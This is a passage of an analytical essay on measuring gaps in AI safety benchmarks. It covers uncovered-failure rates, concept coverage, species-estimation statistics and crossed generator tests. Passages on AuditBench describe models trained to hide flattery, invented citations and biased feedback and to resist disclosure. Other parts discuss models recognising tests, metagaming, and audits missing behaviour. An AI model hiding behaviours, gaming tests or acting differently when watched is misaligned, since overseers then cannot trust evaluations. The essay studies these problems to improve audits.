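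The high rates for ToolSafety may be overstated. Chen and colleagues derived the rules from a sample of 50 conversations in each environment, although they could have used 6,234 from the full dataset. Some of the failures they count as uncovered may therefore resemble cases elsewhere in the dataset.

### A missing pattern or an ignored rule

The uncovered rate counts failures that none of the rules prevented. Such a failure may follow a pattern that the benchmark omits, or the benchmark may include the pattern and have supplied a suitable rule that the agent didn't follow.

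Results for newer models suggest that the uncovered rate depends heavily on how well a model follows rules. In a banking environment from Agent-SafetyBench, the rate was 6.6% for GPT-5 and 37.2% for Qwen3-32B. Chen and colleagues attribute GPT-5's low rates to its stronger safety training and ability to apply the rules to new situations. If so, much of the difference between the two rates comes from the models rather than from what the benchmark omits.

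GPT-5's lower uncovered rate is also an imperfect measure of omissions, because a safer model might handle a situation well even if the benchmark has no rule for it. The rate would not include that omission.

A model can also get a low rate because it is not capable enough to complete a harmful action, such as sending an email to the wrong person. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rates on Agent-SafetyBench, but with the rules in place it completed only 52% to 64% of ordinary, harmless tasks, compared with 80% to 88% for GPT-4o mini. Li and colleagues report that the developers of WASP, a test of web agents, call a similar effect "security by incompetence".

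#### How the rules affect the rate

The agent gets another chance with every rule, and a single safe attempt removes a case. Suppose the rules have no effect and the agent behaves unsafely in 90% of attempts at a particular kind of case. If its attempts are independent, the chance that such a case survives is

0.9ⁿ,

where n is the number of rules. That is 48% with 7 rules and 12% with 20. An environment with more rules could therefore appear better covered even if none of the rules helped. On the other hand, a case that does survive has failed between 7 and 20 times in a row, which is good evidence that the problem is real.

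The published algorithm also adds each rule to the agent's original instructions separately. If preventing a failure requires two rules at once, SafeAudit will count the failure as uncovered even if the benchmark supplied both.

Chen and colleagues checked several other possible problems. The rate varied with the order of the rules, with a standard deviation of 5 to 9 points. Adding the full set of rules reduced success on harmless tasks by 4 to 8 points, so the rules did not make the agents refuse everything. Using a different judge lowered the rate for GPT-4o mini in the email environment from 56.4% to 45.8%, but SafeAudit still found more failures than a simpler generator.

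#### Checking whether the patterns are new

The most direct evidence comes from comparing the remaining failures with the original benchmark. GPT-5-mini described each case by how the error arose, when it arose and what distinguished the right action from the wrong one. An error might arise, for example, from an ambiguous request or outdated information. A case counted as new if it differed from every case in the benchmark in at least one of these respects.

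In most environments, more than half of the remaining failures were new by this standard. The benchmarks seem to omit some patterns, but many of the other failures had patterns that the benchmarks already included. If the uncovered rate is 56% and half of those failures are new, only 28% of the generated cases have a pattern that the benchmarks omit. The paper's introduction gives a much lower figure for new patterns, about 11%, but the two figures may have different denominators.

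The standard for a new pattern is also fairly easy to meet, and a language model applied it. A useful control would derive the rules from half of a benchmark's cases and test them on the other half. If 30% of the held-back cases still failed, a similar failure rate on newly generated cases would be weak evidence that the benchmark had left something out.

#### What the enumerator looks for

SafeAudit's enumerator is a language model, so it can miss the same situations as any other generator. It also works within the environments that the benchmark provides. If a benchmark has no medical environment, SafeAudit will not detect the missing questions about children's medicine.

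The enumerator's instructions also raise the uncovered rate, because they tell it to favour patterns that resist rules and to discard any that a simple rule would block. It then writes cases in which the request implies that somebody has already checked the details, which pressures the agent to skip its own check. These are reasonable ways to find failures, but they select for the property that the rate is supposed to measure.

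The uncovered rate depends heavily on the choice of generator. For GPT-4o mini in the email environment, it was 56.4% with SafeAudit's enumerator, 40.0% with an adapted version of an earlier system called SIRAJ, and 31.8% with a model that simply listed possible failures. The target and the environment were the same each time, so the rate does not measure the share of all relevant situations that the benchmark omits.

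Chen and colleagues also present the rate as a coverage curve. In two environments, it rose as they increased the number of new cases from 10 to 100, then levelled off. But any percentage tends to settle as the sample grows, so a level curve does not show that the enumerator has found most of the missing patterns. Counting distinct new patterns would be more informative, and researchers can use such counts to estimate statistically how many remain unseen.

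SafeAudit is more convincing as a way to find particular omissions. In one case, a user asked the agent to reply to an email about an invoice and use the payment link it contained. The agent replied to the right email but took the link from another, possibly malicious one. If the original benchmark contains nothing similar, this case reveals a gap regardless of the overall rate, and developers can add the case to the next version.

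### Comparing a benchmark with a model's concepts

A third method uses a language model's internal representations instead of new test cases. As a model reads text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses each list as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many features respond to a recognisable concept, such as cooking times or polite refusals, and a language model can label them from the text that activates them.

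Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, use such a dictionary as a list of things that a benchmark could cover. They run the benchmark's inputs through a model and record how strongly each concept responds. The coverage of concept c in benchmark b is

coverage(b, c) = S(b, c) / S̄(b).

S(b, c) is the sum, over all test items in benchmark b, of concept c's average activation across each item's tokens. S̄(b) is the mean of S(b, c) over all the concepts in the dictionary. If three concepts have totals of 6, 3 and 0, the mean is 3, and dividing each total by it gives coverage of 2, 1 and 0. Averaging over tokens prevents long test items from dominating the result.

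The researchers tested ten benchmarks with a dictionary of about 45,000 labelled concepts from Llama 3.1 8B and found 314 concepts that were missing from all ten. One was labelled "The assistant explaining why it needs more information". A model should do this if a parent asks about a dose without giving the child's weight.

Individual benchmarks missed far more, and all but one lacked at least 30% of the concepts. Most of these absences are harmless, since a mathematics test doesn't need to cover football. The researchers therefore used Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick out the missing concepts that seemed relevant to each benchmark. This helps people search a very long list, but it relies on a language model to identify the relevant ones.

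Some of the findings are easy to check, such as the low coverage of computer security and compilation in SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. Both were among its least covered concepts, and none of the twelve software projects it draws on is a compiler or a security tool. The scores stayed stable when the researchers repeatedly removed a random fifth of the test items.

There is much less evidence about safety benchmarks. Only two of the ten main benchmarks, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs, are about social bias, and most of the others test facts, mathematics or reasoning. The measure also uses only the input to each test, while many of the missing concepts describe what the assistant does in its reply. Some concepts may therefore be missing because the method leaves out replies.

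A prompt can activate the right concept in a model without being a useful test. For example, a prompt that mentions a child's medicine might give the model no opportunity to recommend a dangerous dose.

#### The comparison with garak

Bohacek and colleagues also compared their method with garak, an automated scanner that sends a model prompts designed to expose weaknesses. The comparison tested a related measure that finds weaknesses in a model rather than gaps in a benchmark. For each concept, this measure averages the model's scores on the test items, giving more weight to items that activate the concept strongly. A concept with an average close to zero counts as a weakness.

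The researchers used only 11 of garak's 33 test categories, chosen by hand, because their method does not analyse jailbreaks. A language model matched each category with concepts from the dictionary. The method identified every weakness that garak had found, in three categories for Llama 3.1 8B and nine for Gemma 2 2B.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the method flagged nearly every category. For Gemma, it flagged all 11, so it could not have missed any of the nine that garak had found. For Llama, it flagged nine of the 11, and a random choice of nine would have had a 28/55 chance, or about 51%, of including all three that garak had found.

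For Gemma, whose dictionary has about 16,000 concepts, the method also reported more than 10,000 weaknesses outside garak's categories. Some of these may be real, but a list that includes most of the dictionary does little to help developers decide what to test. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that a concept can score badly just because it appears in difficult questions.

#### One model's concepts as the standard

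The method can find a gap only if the missing concept is in the dictionary. If Llama has no internal concept for a particular danger, or the autoencoder fails to pick it out, a benchmark can omit that danger without losing coverage. Bohacek and colleagues say their method cannot detect concepts absent from the model.

This is a particular problem when the dictionary comes from a model in a family being tested. Models in that family may fail in a situation because they do not represent an important distinction, such as the difference between a safe dose for an adult and one for a small child. The dictionary would then lack the concept that testers most need to look for.

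A dictionary from another model family might include a concept that the first one lacks. When the researchers repeated their Llama analysis with Gemma's smaller dictionary, the overall distributions were similar and many of the same themes appeared, although the individual concepts did not match one to one. This suggests that the broad findings do not depend on a single dictionary. However, the results would also be similar if both models had learned from similar text and lacked some of the same concepts.

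## Estimating the failures that no generator has found

An outside list of risks can reveal a gap only if the missing risk is on the list. Some statistical methods need no list, because they estimate how much a search has left to find from how often it finds the same things again. If a generator has produced 500 failures and nearly all of them repeat earlier ones, it probably has little left to find, but it probably has more if many kinds of failure have appeared only once.

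### The chance that the next failure is new

Suppose testers run a generator until a target has failed in 500 scenarios, then sort the failures into types, such as "wrong dose for a child". Fifteen types have appeared exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be a new type is

U = f₁ / n = 15 / 500 = 3%,

where f₁ is the number of types seen once and n is the number of failures. Alan Turing devised the method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

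To see why the estimate works, suppose we pick one of the 500 failures at random. Fifteen of them are the only examples of their type, so there is a 3% chance that the one we pick would be new to someone who had seen only the other 499.

The 3% is a share of failures. If one scenario in 20 makes the target fail, the testers needed about 10,000 scenarios to collect their 500 failures, and the chance that the next scenario reveals a new type is 0.15%.

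The estimate also describes the next draw from the same generator, with the same seed and settings, which may be very different from the next user's prompt. If the generator never writes about children's medicine, family X's failures on that subject add nothing to f₁ or n, so the estimate stays at 3% even if X gets every child's dose wrong.

Even for the same generator, 500 failures give only a rough answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz: with a probability of at least 1 − γ, the estimate is wrong by no more than

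1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / n).

For 500 failures and 95% confidence, the margin is about 23 percentage points, so the guarantee allows a true chance as high as 26%. Reducing the margin to one point would take more than 250,000 failures. The actual error is usually much smaller, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible mixture of types. An older result puts the mean squared error below 1/n for n failures. Here that means a typical error of less than 4.5 points, but even that bound is larger than the estimate.

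Some ordinary features of a benchmark pipeline make the estimate meaningless. If a filter removes duplicates before anyone counts them, every failure type has one example and the estimate is 100%, so testers have to count the failures before deduplication. The method also assumes that the chance of drawing each type stays the same, so it doesn't strictly apply to a generator that developers steer away from its earlier ideas.

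### Two generators with failures in common

Good-Turing estimates the chance of finding a new type of failure, but a developer may also want to know how many types remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with two generators.

Suppose generator A finds 40 types of failure, generator B finds 30, and 24 types are on both lists. B has found 24 of A's 40 types, or 60%. If B finds 60% of all types, its 30 types are 60% of the total, so the estimate is

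40 × 30 / 24 = 50.

Together the generators have found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 types, which leaves four. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*, which estimates the number of infections from two medical databases, uses an adjusted formula that works better for small samples. Here it gives

(41 × 31) / 25 − 1 = 49.8,

with a 95% interval that runs from the 46 types already found to about 55.

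Now suppose there are 30 further types that neither generator would propose. The true total is 80, but A still finds 40 types, B still finds 30, and they still have 24 in common. The estimate is therefore still 50, with the same narrow interval. The testers think they have found 92% of the types when they have found 58%.

#### Why similar generators give too low a total

The estimate can be too low even when the generators' shared blind spot is less complete than this. Suppose there are 100 types of failure, and both generators always find the 20 most obvious. Of the other 80, A finds a quarter and B finds an eighth, independently. On average, A finds 40 types, B finds 30, and 22.5 of these are the same, so the estimate is about 53. Together they find 47.5, so the testers would expect about six more types, although more than 50 remain.

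The overlap is large because some failures are easy for every generator to find. If the lists of 40 and 30 types had been drawn independently and at random from the 100, they would have shared about 12, and the estimate would have been 100.

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with medical records. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* discusses deaths at work in Norway, where a physician who examines a body is likely to know whether the police and labour inspectors are already involved. Deaths in one register are therefore more likely to be in another, which makes the estimated total too low. The study cites a warning that nobody can directly test whether two sources are independent, or whether every case is equally likely to appear in them.

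*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because checking how far two sources depend on each other requires a third. Only one of the studies it reviewed used three. For safety benchmarks, the third source could be a database of real incidents or a group of specialists. A third language model would probably help less, since *Artificial Hivemind* found that models from different developers produce similar output.

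The estimate can also be too high. If developers tell B to avoid A's topics, the overlap shrinks. With only six types in common, the formula gives 200.

### Software testing as species discovery

These methods came to software testing through ecology. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program a huge number of automatically generated inputs to see whether any make it crash. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input the fuzzer generates as a caught animal and each kind of program behaviour as a species.

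In one example, Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL on a library that reads image files and counted each different path through the library's code as a species.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input finds a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
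| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

The chance in the fourth row is the Good-Turing estimate. The last row uses another estimate, Chao1, which puts the total number of species at approximately

S + f₁² / (2 × f₂),

where S is the number found so far and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. After 12 hours AFL had found 4,944 paths, and 447² / (2 × 70) is about 1,427, so the estimated total was about 6,370. Without these figures, a tester would know only that AFL had found its latest path 18 minutes earlier. Böhme found that the time since the last discovery was a very unreliable guide, because it could change by a factor of 10,000 within seconds.

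The figure of 97.9% was too high. It implies a total of about 5,200 paths, but after a week AFL had found 5,392, and the Chao1 estimate of the total was then 5,408. Chao1 is better understood as a minimum, because very rare species may not have appeared yet.

Chao1 can greatly underestimate the number of missing types. Suppose 1% of the failures that a language-model generator produces are spread evenly over 1,000 very rare types. A sample of 500 failures will include about five from this group, almost certainly all of different types. If every other type has appeared many times, Good-Turing correctly estimates a 1% chance that the next failure will be of a new type. But the version of Chao1 for small counts, which replaces the added term with f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)), estimates that ten types are missing, when the number is 995. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that a slowing rate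 of discovery does not mean that a search is nearly complete.

Böhme tested the estimates on six programs, with 8.2 months of fuzzing in total, and found that they were fairly accurate and improved as the number of inputs grew. This was true even though AFL breaks one of their assumptions by reusing inputs that have led to new paths, which can cause sudden jumps in coverage. Ten minutes into the run on the image library, AFL had reached 70.5% of the program's statements. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%. A safety generator that builds on its successful attacks could produce similar jumps.

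All the estimates apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate. Böhme compares the fuzzer to a net that cannot catch animals smaller than its mesh, however many times a biologist uses it.

#### A stopping rule for lists of categories

Researchers now use the same estimates to decide when a list of categories is complete. *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) sorted about 170 analyses of security flaws into categories. It counted the list as complete only when the Good-Turing chance of a new category was below 5% and the Chao1 estimate of the total was less than one category above the number found.

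The second condition is a useful addition. The generator with 500 failures and 15 types seen once would pass the first condition, at 3%, but would pass the second only if it had more than 112 types seen exactly twice. With only five such types, Chao1 would estimate at least 22 missing types.

Most published lists of language-model errors leave out the figures needed to estimate how many types of error remain unfound. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) reports that these lists give the final number of types but not how that number grew as researchers examined more errors. A benchmark's developers could easily fix this by publishing how many times each type of failure appeared before filtering.

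These methods neither identify the missing failures nor replace methods for measuring a rare failure that testers can already describe. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested one such measurement method on 41 targets, and most of its estimates were consistent with direct counts. A developer could use a method of this kind to find out how often a model gets children's doses wrong, but only once someone suspects that it sometimes does.

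### From the next draw to the next user

Developers usually care more about the failures that the next user will meet than about those in the generator's next scenario. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes applying the Good-Turing formula to reports from people who try software before its release. If these people report defects n times and s of the defects appear in only one report, the paper uses s/n as an upper bound on the chance that a user will meet a defect that testing missed.

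The formula is the same as Böhme's, but the sample consists of users instead of fuzzer inputs, so a defect's frequency reflects how many people encounter it. A fuzzer may trigger a bug often because of how it generates inputs, even if no user would ever trigger it.

The bound depends on several assumptions:

- Each report records a real encounter, so a defect that affects 50 testers appears 50 times. Public bug databases do not work, because people usually file a defect once.
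- The testers resemble future users, and their encounters are exchangeable, meaning that the order of the reports carries no information. Groups of people who use the software in the same way could violate this.
- The software does not change while the reports come in.

The last assumption matters because one defect can hide another. Suppose a chatbot refuses every question about children's medicine. Testers report the refusals, developers fix them, and the chatbot then starts giving wrong doses. The old reports don't cover the wrong doses, so the developers have to collect new reports and calculate s/n again.

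The term "upper bound" also overstates the result, because s/n is at least as large as the true chance only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true chance averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as large as the true chance in only 53% of samples. That share was 57% with 50 reports and 89% with 100.

The estimate's built-in safety margin is tiny. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites a proof that the average excess is at most 1/n, or 0.2 percentage points for 500 reports, which is far less than the typical random error. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge that the estimate is noisy and suggest adding a margin for sampling error.

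In the same simulation, the probabilities of the 20 defects add up to 1, so every user meets exactly one. In practice, many users meet none, and s/n is then the share of defect encounters that involve a new defect. Converting that share to a chance per user requires a count of the users who met no defect.

The researchers tested the method only on invented populations. To apply it to a chatbot, a developer would need a sample of real conversations and a reliable way of recognising failures in them. Crashes are easy to log automatically, but a parent who gets a wrong dose from the chatbot may never find out. A failure that nobody recognises is missing from both s and n. The method also gives a fatal dose and a spelling mistake the same weight, which the researchers suggest changing in future work.

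### What counts as the same failure

All these estimates depend on how testers group similar items. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much this can matter when a language model produces the sample. The researchers collected "units", short pieces of wording that change a model's performance on a task when added to the prompt, and wanted to know how many useful units they had not yet found.

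The researchers drew three batches of 60 units for each of five benchmarks and plotted the Good-Turing estimate as the sample grew. They call the result a missing-mass curve because it shows how much of the total probability belongs to units that have not yet appeared. If the curve falls towards zero, the model is running out of new units.

They grouped units by word overlap, which is the number of words two units share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. Two units counted as the same if their overlap was at least 0.5 under the strict rule, or at least 0.25 under the loose rule. Applied to failures, "wrong ibuprofen dose for toddler" and "wrong cough syrup dose" would count as one type under the loose rule, because they share two of seven distinct words, and as two types under the strict rule.

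Under the strict rule, nearly every unit counted as its own type, and the estimated chance of finding a new type stayed close to 100%. Under the loose rule, the same units gave finite estimates of the total number of types, from about 191 for HoVer, a fact-checking test, to about 550 for IFBench, an instruction-following test. Spangher and colleagues conclude that whether a search appears complete depends on how finely the researchers divide its results.

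The estimated totals also varied with the model that proposed the units and the batches included. For HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, the estimate was 337 with a small Qwen model and 1,061 with a more advanced model. Leaving out one of the three batches changed the first estimate to between 159 and 498, depending on the batch. When the researchers resampled whole batches, the lower limit fell to 23. Units from the same batch are not fully independent, so 180 of them contain less information than the formula assumes.

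These units are pieces of a prompt, not failures, so the totals don't apply to safety benchmarks, but the grouping problem does. A team that labels 500 failures broadly might find 15 types that appear only once, while a team using narrower labels on the same transcripts might find 300. The first team would report a 3% chance of a new type and the second 60%. Narrower labels could also double a capture-recapture estimate to 100 types if they reduced the matches between generators A and B from 24 to 12 without changing the number of types each generator found. Figures for two model families are therefore comparable only if the testers used the same grouping rule for both.

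The number of missing types is also a poor measure of their importance. On four of the five benchmarks, units that appeared once improved performance more than units that appeared three or more times. On HotpotQA, the average gain was 0.027 for units that appeared once and 0.004 for the more frequent ones. Spangher and colleagues had assumed they could judge the value of unseen units from the falling value of those already found, but this result suggests their approach undervalues unseen units.

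### Testing whether an audit finds planted weaknesses

Planted weaknesses, like those in Bloom's quirky models, test an evaluation more directly. But Bloom's seeds described each quirk, and a weakness is harder to find when the auditor doesn't know what to look for, as is normally the case with a coverage gap.

AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues released in February 2026, tests this harder task. They trained 14 hidden behaviours into copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Some of these behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many conversations, while others appear only in particular circumstances. The narrower ones include giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and inventing citations when asked for sources on AI safety.

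They taught each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, from example conversations and from invented documents that described the model as having the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to disclose it, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. All 56 showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target and usually had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model checked whether any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

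| Added tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the usual chat format. Prefilling means writing the first words of the target's answer for it. Steering changes the target's internal activity as it answers. The helper model writes a varied set of prompts and runs them all. Without the helper model, text completion, prefilling and writing the user's message did no better than ordinary chat, at about 35%.

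#### Why useful tools did not always help

A tool can reveal good evidence without helping the agent find the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

Agents often failed to use the tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper model, the agent never tried it. When agents used prefilling, they often supplied words that the target would probably have written anyway.

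Tools could also distract the agent. Petri's transcripts came from its standard seeds, which mostly describe high-stakes opportunities for sabotage. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and half of those with summaries tested ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Agents with the summaries found the model that withholds information to protect animals in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for agents with no added tool. But they found the model that defers to mistaken users more often, in 41 of 64 runs compared with 17. A gap in a tool's seeds can therefore lead an agent that relies on the tool to miss behaviour it could have found by itself.

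Finally, agents sometimes saw the evidence but misinterpreted it. Petri's summaries of one model plainly described its growing enthusiasm during conversations, which agents mistook for flattery.

Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the target. On average across the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents. They succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had stronger training against confessing. For that group, nine of the 12 tools produced worse results than ordinary chat.

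### How much a clean audit should reassure

A detection rate makes it possible to calculate what a clean result is worth. Let π be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a particular weakness, and let d be the chance that the audit finds it if it is there. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability that the weakness is there after a clean result is

π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + 1 − π).

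With a prior probability of 30% and a detection rate of 50%, the probability that the failure exists despite a clean result is 0.15 / 0.85, or about 18%. With a detection rate of 90%, it is 0.03 / 0.73, or about 4%. A clean result can therefore leave a substantial risk or a small one, and the audit alone does not show which.

Repeating the audit helps only if the second audit can find weaknesses that the first missed. Two independent audits that each detect half of all weaknesses together detect 75%, and two clean results reduce the probability that a weakness exists from 30% to about 10%. If both audits always miss the same weaknesses, the probability stays at 18%, where it was after the first clean result.

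False alarms also matter, because an audit that flags every model has a detection rate of 100% but is useless. If an audit detects 50% of weaknesses but also flags 20% of sound models, a model that passes still has a 21% probability of having the weakness. AuditBench does not measure the false-alarm rate, since every one of its models has a hidden behaviour and the agent always makes ten guesses. Its success rates cannot be used directly as the detection rate, d, but they show that d could vary widely. With no false alarms, detection rates of 51.3% and 22.2% would leave probabilities of 17% and 25%.

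In July 2026, Alexa Pan examined Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview and argued that this detection rate is poorly established. If so, a developer cannot tell whether a clean result leaves a probability closer to 18% or to 4%. The forum post *calibrating alignment evals* similarly complains that when a model passes 97% of a safety benchmark, testers often cannot say what the smallest misalignment it would have detected is.

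Pan's conclusion is well supported. Kaur points out that laboratories seldom publish detection rates, and the published ones may be a poor guide to how often audits find natural weaknesses. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training of the kind they used can leave clear traces inside a model, so their planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop during ordinary training. Planted behaviours are also limited to those somebody thought of. If the people who plant weaknesses and the people who design the audit share the same ideas about what can go wrong, the measured rate will overstate how often the audit finds weaknesses that neither group thought of.

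A review before deployment can miss important behaviour, as happened with Mythos Preview. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before using the model more widely inside the company. Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviours emerged only afterwards, during monitored internal use. This single case does not provide a detection rate.

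One reply to Pan is that a developer can also use monitoring, which later revealed the behaviours in this case, but monitoring has a detection rate too. Three days after publishing the risk report, Anthropic (2026) corrected it to say that red-teamers had tested one key component of the monitoring system rather than the whole system.

Another reply is that AuditBench understates what a good audit can do, because its agent ran on a small model with a limited budget. A stronger auditor might detect far more. Its developers could show this by running it on a mix of models with and without planted weaknesses, and publishing the detection rate and false-alarm rate for each kind of weakness.

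## Testing several generators against several model families

Planted weaknesses show how well an audit finds failures that somebody already thought of. Testers can also look for gaps by comparing generators in a crossed test, where every model family receives every generator's prompts. One generator's prompts may cover a failure that another's miss. The studies of self-bias in mathematics and translation used this design, and with some changes it would also suit safety benchmarks.

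### How to run a crossed test

1. Testers choose generators from several families and give them all the same seed, settings and number of prompts to write. Each generator runs several times, because a category can be missing from a single run by chance.
2. People sort all the prompts into one list of categories without knowing which generator wrote them. Otherwise, "medication advice" from one generator and "child health" from another could look like different subjects.
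3. Every prompt goes to every target, with the same number of attempts. Each family contributes several models. Nobody filters the prompts by difficulty first, since that would bring in the weaknesses of whichever model did the filtering.
4. One judge grades all the answers. Other judges, including one from each family, then regrade the same answers.
5. The testers keep separate results for each generator, family and category.

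With three generators, 1,000 prompts from each, and three models from each of three families, this produces 27,000 answers.

OpenAI and Anthropic carried out a partial version in early summer 2025 by running their own safety tests on each other's models. They published the findings that August. OpenAI found that its own o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 did best overall on its scheming tests, which check whether models secretly pursue their own aims, so these tests did not simply favour the company that ran them. But the two companies tested different things in different ways, which makes it hard to separate the effect of who wrote a test from the effect of what it measured.

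### Reading the table

Suppose a crossed test of families A, B and C, with one generator from each, gives these failure rates:

| | Family A | Family B | Family C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 3% | 8% | 9% | 6.7% |
| Generator B | 9% | 4% | 10% | 7.7% |
| Generator C | 8% | 9% | 5% | 7.3% |
| Average | 6.7% | 7.0% | 8.0% | 7.2% |

Each generator's test ranks its own family safest. A reader who saw only one row would get one of three different winners.

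Family A's 3% is not evidence of self-bias by itself, because generator A may write easy tests and family A may be relatively safe. The averages allow for both. If nothing else were going on, family A's rate on its own generator's test would be the row average plus the column average minus the overall average:

6.67 + 6.67 − 7.22 = 6.11%.

The actual rate is 3.1 points lower than predicted. The rates for families B and C on their own tests are 3.4 and 3.1 points lower than predicted, and the other six rates are 1.2 to 1.9 points higher than predicted.

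These figures understate the advantage, because each family's low failure rate on its own test also pulls down the averages used for the prediction. Compared directly, the families fail 4.0% of the time on their own tests and 8.8% on the others, so the full advantage is 4.8 points.

Some of this could be due to chance. If the nine results are independent and each generator writes 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the 3.1-point difference is about 0.5 points. With 100 prompts each, it is about 1.6 points, and the result for family A alone would be barely distinguishable from noise.

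Averaging the three tests puts family A slightly ahead of family B. If testers leave out the tests written by each family's own generator, A and B both fail 8.5% of the time and C fails 9.5%. C is last either way, but A leads B only when those tests are included.

### Tracing the difference to categories

The table shows that each family has an advantage on its own test. To find out whether a coverage gap causes that advantage, testers have to compare the categories.

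Suppose all three generators propose a shared set of categories, and only B and C add children's medicine, which makes up a fifth of B's prompts and a sixth of C's. Family A fails 3% of the time in the shared categories, whoever wrote the prompts, and 33% of the time on children's medicine. Its rates on the other two tests are then

0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 33 = 9% and (5/6) × 3 + (1/6) × 33 = 8%,

which match the table. Without the children's medicine prompts, family A fails 3% of the time on all three tests, so the missing category explains the whole difference. If family A had still failed 9% and 8% of the time in the shared categories, the testers would have to look for another cause.

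The next step is to ask generator A for prompts about children's medicine. If family A fails a third of these as well, generator A can write the prompts but omitted the category, and adding it to the seed solves the problem. If family A fails only 5% of them, there is also a gap inside the category. For example, generator A might always state the child's weight, while family A's mistakes happen because parents leave it out.

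Testers who compare many categories will find some differences by chance. With 50 categories and the usual 5% significance threshold, they should expect two or three false positives, so they need to confirm each finding with new prompts.

### Other reasons for a low rate

A family can do well on its own generator's test for reasons unrelated to coverage. Subtracting the averages corrects for some of these. For example, if a judge is equally lenient towards all of family A's answers, family A's rate falls on all three tests, and so does its column average.

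Judge bias is a bigger problem when each generator also grades its own test, because a judge's leniency toward its own family then affects the same-family results, which are the ones that look suspicious. Using one judge throughout prevents this. That judge could still miss failures that family A makes on generator A's prompts, so testers should regrade the answers with judges from other families and have people grade a sample from all nine combinations of generator and family.

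The prompts' wording may also matter, since models may respond differently to text that resembles their own. Testers can have a model from outside the three families reword every prompt without changing what it asks. If family A's rate on its own test then rises towards 6.1%, the wording was at least partly responsible for the lower rate. Testers also need to check that the overall failure rate stays about the same, because the rewording could have made the requests milder.

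Refusal habits are hard to separate from safety. If family A refused any request containing certain alarming words, and generator A put those words in nearly every harmful prompt, the family would pass without distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones. Pairing each prompt with a harmless one that contains the same words would expose the habit. In 2023, Anthropic described a simple case of this problem, in which a model got a perfect score on a test of social bias because it was not answering the questions.

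In the 2025 exchange, Claude models refused as many as 70% of the questions on OpenAI's hallucination tests, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often and gave more false answers. Scoring models only on false answers would favour Claude, while scoring them only on correct answers could favour OpenAI's models.

#### When the target recognises a test

Family A may also recognise generator A's scenarios as tests. Testers can count signs of this in the transcripts for each combination of generator and family, then put the same requests into settings taken from real use. If family A's advantage disappears in those settings, recognising the tests is a likely explanation for it.

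Awareness of being tested may not always improve a model's behaviour. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen when that is not part of the scenario, and found that it increased during some of the training of o3 and newer models. A later study, summarised in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026), found that models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests still helped identify the safer models.

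Counting visible signs that a model recognises a test will also miss some cases. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

### Differential item functioning

Exam boards have a well-developed method for a similar problem. Suppose American and Indian pupils do equally well overall on a mathematics exam, but the Americans do much worse on a question about cricket averages. The question probably depends on knowing the rules of cricket. It shows differential item functioning (DIF), which means an item is harder for one group than another at the same level of ability.

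The comparison must hold ability constant, because a group that knows less mathematics will do worse on most of the exam even if every question is fair. In the earlier item response formula, DIF means that an item's difficulty, b, differs between groups. When the item's discrimination, a, is 1, raising b by 1 cuts a 50% chance of passing to 27%.

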